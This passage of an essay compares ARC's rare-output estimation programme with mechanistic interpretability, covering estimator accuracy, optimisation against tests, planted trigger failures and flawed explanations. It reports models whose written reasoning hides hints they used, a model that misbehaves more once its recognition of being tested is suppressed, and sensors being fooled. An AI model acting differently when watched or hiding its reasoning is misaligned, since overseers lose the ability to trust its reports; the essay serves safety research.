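where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it. After learning only the digit for √101, the estimator's guess is 90.5. If we ask what it expects to guess after learning the digit for √102 as well, the answer should still be 90.5.

The second condition, error orthogonality, also covers estimates of other quantities:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. Suppose the estimator expected its guess for Y to be too low whenever its guess for X was high. It could improve the guess for Y by adding a multiple of the guess for X. The condition requires it to have used that information already.

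Neither condition is enough to identify a good estimator. A program might satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own guesses and handling them as a special case. The conditions are also hard to use when designing an estimator, because they concern how the estimator analyses its own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a chosen set of problems. An estimator f is then accurate with respect to a predictor X if

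E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

This version had difficulties with two test problems. For the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables, the researchers proved that finding an exactly accurate linear combination of simple estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution. For the permanent of a grid of numbers, an accurate combination was easy to calculate but sometimes gave a negative estimate for a grid with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. A more natural combination avoided negative estimates but failed the accuracy condition. The choice of problems to average over also seemed arbitrary. The researchers rejected this approach and had no other formal condition that satisfied them.

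Even a perfect version of these conditions wouldn't prevent selective arguments. Before the estimator sees any digits, its estimate is 90, and revealing nine particular digits should leave it there on average. This is reasonable if someone names the nine in advance, but it fails if someone looks at all 20 and picks the nine largest. The 2024 paper lists such cherry-picking as a separate open problem. Surprise accounting might help a search find better arguments, but it wouldn't stop bad ones from skewing the estimate.

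### When a search optimises against the test

A machine that searches through many explanations can produce a misleading one by chance, without any intent to deceive. Suppose developers test each explanation on 20 outputs whose probabilities they have measured, and a worthless explanation has a 50 per cent chance of coming close enough on each. It would pass all 20 about one time in a million. A search through ten million worthless explanations would therefore find about ten that pass, and on 20 new outputs each of these would typically get only about ten right.

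Testing the explanation on outputs kept out of the search exposes this problem, provided that developers don't keep searching until an explanation passes that test too. The test doesn't expose errors that affect only kinds of output missing from both the search and the test.

Training a network to lower its estimated risk creates a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 networks all have a true failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and an estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The network with the lowest estimate will probably appear more than 1,000 times safer than it is. Choosing it lowers the estimate but not the true risk. Gradient descent can search much more effectively, because it can make millions of small changes to the weights, each chosen to lower the estimate.

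For example, a method that tracks only means and covariances can't detect that one variable is the product of two others. Suppose the third of three variables starts as a copy of the first, which the method handles correctly, and training turns it into the product of the first two. The estimated probability that all three equal 1 falls from 1/4 to 1/8, but the true probability is still 1/4. If the bad output requires all three variables to equal 1 in ten such groups at once, its true probability is about one in a million before and after the change, while the estimate falls to about one in a billion.

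A developer could train with one estimator and test with another that training never uses. But if the second estimator wrongly approves one dangerous network in 100, and the developer retrains after each rejection, the chance of a wrong approval within 100 attempts is about 63 per cent.

### Checking estimates where the answer is known

The simplest check is to compare an estimator's results with sampling for outputs common enough to count. This can show that the estimator is bad, but passing the check doesn't show that it works for much rarer outputs.

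Suppose a bad output occurs when a number inside a network exceeds a limit. On almost every input, the number follows a standard Gaussian distribution, which the estimator models correctly. On one input in a billion, a mechanism the estimator missed sets the number to 10. With a limit of 3.72, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁴, and the true probability is higher by only one part in 100,000. A tester would need about 10¹⁴ runs to detect the difference. With a limit of 7.03, the estimate is 10⁻¹², but the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, or 1,000 times higher.

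Testing at several probability levels would help if the error grew steadily as outputs became rarer, as QLD's overestimates did in the language-model experiments. But the missed mechanism's effect is still too small to notice at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.

Checking the parts of an explanation separately may help less than it seems to. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a failure requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is again 10⁻¹². In a billion runs, a tester should see each condition about 100,000 times and each pair about ten times. If all these counts come out as predicted and the three conditions never occur together, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 × 10⁻⁹, the same bound that a billion runs without a failure would give with no explanation at all.

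The tester could do better by generating inputs that already meet the first two conditions, as splitting does. Among 100,000 randomly chosen inputs of this kind, about ten should meet the third. The explanation would show where to sample, and sampling would confirm its estimate for that route to failure but wouldn't reveal any route the explanation left out.

### Planted failures and other checks

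Developers can test an estimator on much rarer events by planting a failure. Suppose each token of an input is drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a developer trains a network to misbehave when an input starts with a particular three-token sequence. That trigger occurs with probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the developer can confirm that it works by typing it in instead of waiting for it to occur at random. A one-token trigger would have probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, which sampling could also measure.

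The network might also misbehave for other reasons, so the trigger's probability is only a lower limit on the true failure rate. Planted failures are therefore a good test for dangerous underestimates. Testers could catch an estimator that gives high risk estimates for everything by varying the trigger's length and checking whether the estimates change accordingly.

If an estimator detected all 59 planted failures, a tester could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 failures of that kind. But failures that arise naturally may have a more complicated structure than a password. Researchers would learn more by planting several kinds of failure and hiding the details from the people who build the estimator.

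Another check is to compare estimators that work in different ways. If two estimators each miss one dangerous mechanism in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 100. But if they rely on the same assumption about the network, they may miss the same one in ten. QLD and GA-AMLS, for instance, would both miss a branch that never affects the final-layer activations they record.

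Separate software teams can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

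A theorem about an estimator comes closest to the certificate that Coq provides, because it can establish the method's accuracy for a whole class of networks without anyone inspecting each explanation. Wu and colleagues proved such a theorem for wide networks with random weights, but it bounds the absolute error, which has to be extremely small to be useful for a probability of 10⁻¹². At width 256, the theorem would guarantee a typical error that small only after about 10²⁶ operations per layer, ignoring constant factors. In experiments, cumulant propagation did much better than this on rare events, but the theorem doesn't establish how far that success extends.

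### Readable explanations that failed

A readable explanation can still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in an early language model by looking at the sentences that activated them most. They found that the same neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a quite different concept in another, even though each description looked convincing for the text it was based on.

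Causal tests have exposed similar problems in accounts of circuits. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which replaces a network's internal activations with those from other inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. When they tested explanations of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, the usual simple account preserved only about a third of the performance it was supposed to explain. More detailed accounts preserved most of it.

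Language models can now write far more explanations than people can. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from it and comparing the predictions with the real activations. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then tested some of the most confident descriptions and found high error rates. Changing the neurons had little or none of the effect that the descriptions implied.

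Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in 2025 that automatic scores for explanations can be high even when the network has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and had a language model describe the features. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained transformers. The features may still have reflected real patterns in the input text, but a good score wasn't evidence that the network had learned anything. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their stricter causal test to rules written by a language model, only a small minority of weights passed, even in the best network.

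Asking a model to explain itself has similar problems. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. Its attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers gave models questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

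Researchers found most of these failures by testing the explanations against the network. A plausible description in ordinary language is in some ways riskier than a trillion unreadable numbers, because readers may feel they have already checked it.

### What a reader can add

A reader can still notice mistakes that no test on similar data would find. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One system produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors recognised that this was because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where better treatment improved their chances. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have supported the rule, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have endangered them. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project,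 later said the team rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, tested whether inspecting explanations helps people judge whether to trust a classifier. They deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using snow in the background. After seeing its predictions, 10 of 27 students with some training in machine learning said they trusted it. After also seeing which parts of the images it had used, only 3 did.

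Being able to inspect a model doesn't always make people better at finding its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants across several experiments to predict apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

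People may be able to read ARC's explanations only in small pieces. In a 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues say that a person might be able to check each deduction in a heuristic argument even if the whole is incomprehensible. If 1 per cent of the steps contained an error that a reader could recognise, checking 1,000 random steps would almost certainly find at least one. But checking every step would not reveal the problem in the square-root example, where all nine steps are correct and the estimate is wrong because of the digits that no step mentions.

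## What is partial progress worth, and how do the two bets compare?

Both programmes can be useful without reaching their full goals. Developers already use incomplete results from interpretability, while ARC's estimates have so far had little practical use. ARC's case depends more on the value of a complete method, although its researchers also expect some benefits if they fall short. The most distinctive benefit would be a way to train a network against failures that nobody has found.

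### Training without a failure to train on

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a network fail and train it to behave better on them. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, points out that this is essentially a special case of training a network to lower an estimated probability.

Suppose g(x) is the probability that a network gives a bad reply to input x. From n inputs, an importance sampler estimates the overall probability as

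P̂ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ g(xᵢ),

where rᵢ is the importance weight of input xᵢ. Gradient descent lowers this estimate by changing the network's weights in the direction

−(1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇g(xᵢ).

An input on which the network practically never fails adds almost nothing to this sum. Training therefore acts on the failures the search found, and rᵢ gives common ones more weight. If the search found none, there is almost nothing to train on.

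An estimate based on extrapolation can still indicate which changes to a network would make a bad output less likely. Suppose the bad output occurs when some number in the network exceeds 6, and the estimator models that number as Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimated probability is about 10⁻⁹. A developer can calculate how each weight affects the mean, and lowering the mean by 0.1 cuts the estimate almost in half. A sample of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no bad outputs before or after the change.

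ARC plans to make this the last step of its method, training a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small.

The published tests are much more modest. ARC tested mechanistic distillation on very narrow networks, with no rare event. In his thesis, Wu trained recurrent networks with fewer than 100 parameters to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task also in *AlgZoo*. Sampling can measure a network's accuracy on this task but can't show how to improve it, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the answer on a sampled input. Developers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead, which rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability. A small network may then waste capacity becoming more confident about answers it already gets right.

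Wu's estimator calculates the accuracy from the weights. Each neuron is either on or off, so it divides the inputs into two groups. The estimator describes each group with a Gaussian, splits the group again at the next neuron, and keeps only the 10,000 most probable groups. It then estimates how often the right answer has the highest logit. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient ascent can raise it.

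Wu trained networks of 16 sizes on cross-entropy until they stopped improving, then continued training them on three other objectives. Two of these use samples: sigmoid separation loss, which concentrates on near misses, and hinge loss, which penalises the network unless the right answer's logit leads by a set margin.

| Objective for further training | Sizes that improved, out of 16 | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
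|---|---:|---:|
| Wu's estimator | 11 | +0.5 |
| Sigmoid separation loss | 14 | +1.6 |
| Hook loss | 4 | −2.0 |

Wu considers this the first compelling example of such an estimator doing better than standard machine learning techniques. The estimator beat cross-entropy at most sizes, but the sampled loss that concentrates on near misses beat it at 13 of the 16 sizes. The networks also started with accuracies between 29 and 86 per cent, so their mistakes were easy to sample. The experiment therefore couldn't show the main expected advantage of an estimator, providing a signal when samples contain no failures.

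### When a wrong number is good enough

One objection to partial progress is that an estimate wrong by several orders of magnitude is worse than none, because a developer could rely on it and release a dangerous model. This objection is serious for release decisions. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10⁻⁹, and an estimator can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. An estimate above 10⁻⁶ is enough to reject the model, but only an estimate below 10⁻¹² is enough to approve it. Both thresholds assume that the developer knows how large the errors can be, which is hard to check for outputs too rare to sample.

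A rough estimate is more useful for comparing two versions of a model. Suppose their true failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. If each error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the estimator will rank the versions correctly about 98 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, it will do so about 76 per cent of the time.

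Training needs even less, because it depends on how the estimate changes as the weights change. If an estimator always returns c times the true probability P, then

log(cP) = log c + log P.

Multiplying an estimate by a constant c doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm, so an estimate that is always 500 times too high gives the same training direction as a correct one.

Wu's results support this. On the smallest of the 16 networks that read four numbers, his estimator was consistently too low by many percentage points, yet training on it improved accuracy more than any other objective did. In a separate experiment with lists of three numbers, he could calculate the accuracy exactly, but for a network with two hidden neurons it was a worse training target than a measure that counted ties as wrong instead of giving them partial credit. Training on the exact accuracy raised it by only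 0.06 percentage points, from 42.52 per cent, while training on the altered measure raised the exact accuracy to 46.2 per cent.

However, an error is harmless only if it stays about the same while the weights change. In the earlier example with three variables, the error changed because training lowered the estimate but not the true probability. Wu found a related problem. When his estimator kept fewer groups of inputs, it became a worse guide to accuracy, and he suggests that training improved results on the largest groups at the expense of the smaller ones. A rare failure would probably be in one of the small groups, which the estimator discards first. The defence of rough estimates is therefore weakest for the failures that ARC most wants to prevent.

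### What ARC would keep

Christiano expected other benefits as well. His earlier post for ARC divided its plan into three steps: define an explanation formally, find explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour has the usual explanation. He thought the second step was the likeliest to fail. If the other two succeeded, which he called "a big if", he expected four "consolation prizes":

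- algorithms that find explanations in practice, even if they don't always work, and insights for interpretability researchers
- solutions to the parts of AI safety that remain once someone can supply explanations
- a precise goal for interpretability, with a way to measure progress towards it
- specific cases in which finding an explanation seems intractable, or clearer reasons why it should be hard

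He thought complete solutions to alignment accounted for only a minority of ARC's expected impact. But ARC hasn't succeeded at the other two steps either. It still has no general heuristic estimator and has largely set aside the third step, mechanistic anomaly detection, so the second prize looks distant.

ARC has made more progress on the third and fourth. Its standard of matching sampling is precise enough for anyone to apply. The 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo* is a specific case that nobody is known to have solved by that standard. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he doesn't think any approach to mechanistic interpretability can handle the *AlgZoo* networks either. He adds that ARC's definition makes it obvious that the work isn't finished.

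A precise goal also makes claims of success easier to examine. One reader claimed in a reply to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, and posted a summary written by a language model but kept the code private. According to the summary, the calculation gave 0.953019, the same figure as sampling. Sampling would need nearly 200 billion runs to be typically accurate to six decimal places, so an independently calculated figure would probably differ slightly from the sampled one. The match may mean that both figures came from the same runs. ARC could settle the question by testing the method on new networks and counting its operations.

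ARC may produce fewer useful results along the way because of its ambition. Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training. A technique that worked only on small or medium-sized networks could still be useful, but ARC might not develop it. The estimation methods closest to practical use, such as importance sampling for harmful replies and forecasts from the worst test requests, came from researchers who weren't trying to explain the whole network.

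### What interpretability already provides

Partial interpretability results are useful for debugging, monitoring and steering a model, none of which requires a complete account of the network. Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict a mistake in how a model closes Python lists. Developers can use a linear probe to monitor a model for harmful requests, or steer it by adding or removing a direction such as the one for refusal.

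Anthropic used interpretability in this way before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the system card, the company's published safety report on the model, researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, much as in the later blackmail experiment. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic couldn't have got this evidence by sampling the unmodified model, but the experiment didn't measure how often the model would fail in real use.

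The value of such evidence depends on what a developer can do with it. Christiano classifies most current interpretability work as a way to detect misalignment or to understand how training produces it. He thinks this work is important, partly because it can support regulation. But he warns that a developer who detects misalignment may have no good way to correct it, and that delaying the model for long would be difficult.

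### The odds that people have given

After leaving ARC, Matolcsi wrote that his colleagues usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while he put the chance at about zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that any higher figure would oblige him to work at ARC, given the stakes. His estimate therefore partly reflects his refusal to let a tiny chance of a huge benefit decide his career. That reasoning is weaker when the alternative could also bring a huge benefit, as complete interpretability might.

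Matolcsi saw a decent chance that ARC would discover something useful by accident, as he thought interpretability researchers had done with sparse autoencoders. He also said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC could use one method to explain several networks that do different algorithmic tasks.

Hilton hoped the research would produce an intermediate result, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. His case for the research therefore didn't depend on ARC's full plan or on a lucky by-product. He expected the framework to be useful for much the same reason that exhaustive interpretability would be, even if nobody could yet say what it would be used for. His later concession about empirical regularities weakens this case.

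In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

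He accepts these odds because ARC's method would be a backup. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Those methods have related weaknesses, so many could fail together. Developers might then gain months or years by slowing down, but probably not decades, and he expects that period to be chaotic. He therefore wants researchers to develop an alternative now.

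Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2 per cent of its current level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If that whole reduction came from the 10 per cent chance of full success, success would lower the risk by a fifth, in this example from 20 to 16 per cent. He expects success to cut the risk by a lot, so the estimate presumably also allows for the chance that someone would have found the method later anyway.

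Readers raised several doubts about what success would be worth:

- A complete explanation of a network doesn't say which behaviour people should want. ARC also needs a formal way to score outcomes, and the researcher who described its programme in 2026 calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.
- The plan seems to need a way to tell whether actions that look harmless now will lead to a catastrophe later.
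- The method may not work on models that keep learning after release, because their weights keep changing.
- Short explanations of how AI systems achieve difficult tasks might help developers build more powerful ones cheaply.

Another reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail, but not for that reason. It requires only that ARC can find explanations about as easily as training finds networks, which is a much narrower claim.

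### An illustrative comparison

A simple way to compare the two programmes is to calculate

expected value = P(full success) × V(full) + P(partial success) × V(partial).

The inputs below are illustrative. Full success is worth 100 for both programmes, because Christiano thinks people should judge the most ambitious interpretability work in the same way as ARC's. The estimation programme's chance of full success is 10 per cent, which is Christiano's estimate. Interpretability's is set lower, at 2 per cent, because he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work, though he describes his preference as biased.

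| Programme | Chance of full success | Chance of partial success only | Value of partial success | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare-output estimation | 10% | 30% | 5 | 11.5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2% | 80% | 5 | 6 |

Estimation has the higher expected value, but almost all of that value comes from the chance of full success. The next table changes one input at a time.

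| Change | Estimation | Interpretability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimation has a 20% chance of full success | 21.5 | 6 |
| Estimation has a 1% chance of full success | 2.5 | 6 |
| Partial estimation is worth nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Interpretability has a 10% chance of full success | 11.5 | 14 |
| Partial interpretability is worth 20 | 11.5 | 18 |

Interpretability becomes the better bet if estimation's chance of full success falls below 4.5 per cent, which lies between Christiano's figure and Matolcsi's. The same happens if partial interpretability is worth more than about 12, or if interpretability's chance of full success is above 7.5 per cent. The value of partial estimation hardly matters with these inputs. Someone who accepts Christiano's odds would prefer estimation even if partial estimation were worth nothing, and someone who accepts Matolcsi's would prefer interpretability unless partial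 estimation were worth more than 20.

The value of partial interpretability depends on whether existing methods could work on superhuman AI. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that they could work but that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. In that case, better monitoring and audits could matter more than a new theory, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. A critic in the discussion argued that no technique now in use has a realistic chance of working on much more capable systems. If the critic is right, partial interpretability is worth less and a complete method from either programme is worth more.

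These totals describe whole programmes, whereas a funder has to choose where to spend the next million dollars. ARC is a small organisation, so extra money might change its chances more than those of a larger field. But money can't help much if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Bets that can fail together

The comparison treats the programmes separately, but Christiano expected their success to be linked. In the post where he predicted shared obstacles, he was also tentatively optimistic that the likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for ARC's plan. Both programmes have to find the structure that training put into a network, whether or not anyone can understand it.

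Suppose, for illustration, that each programme has a 10 per cent chance of full success. If the chances were independent, at least one programme would succeed 19 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone can find this structure efficiently, and that if so, each programme independently has a 50 per cent chance of success. Each still succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one does falls to 15 per cent. If ARC fails, the chance that ambitious interpretability succeeds also drops, from 10 per cent to about 5.6 per cent.

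The link isn't perfect, because some obstacles affect only one programme. Structure that people can't read would stop interpretability but not estimation. Not knowing how often people send a dangerous kind of prompt could ruin an estimate, but an interpretability researcher might still find and remove the mechanism that responds to such prompts.

Partial interpretability is a safer bet because most of its uses don't require a complete account of the network. Combining ARC's work with partial rather than ambitious interpretability therefore spreads the risk better. But a shared obstacle could eventually affect monitoring too. Christiano asked whether an efficient program can always distinguish an action that keeps people safe from one that only fools the sensors. He warned that if it can't, developers couldn't train a reliable detector even with perfectly labelled examples. He had neither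 a strong argument that such a program always exists nor a convincing counterexample.

Christiano now thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. A clear failure on small trained networks would also be evidence against ambitious interpretability, but it would be little evidence about whether a probe can catch a harmful request.
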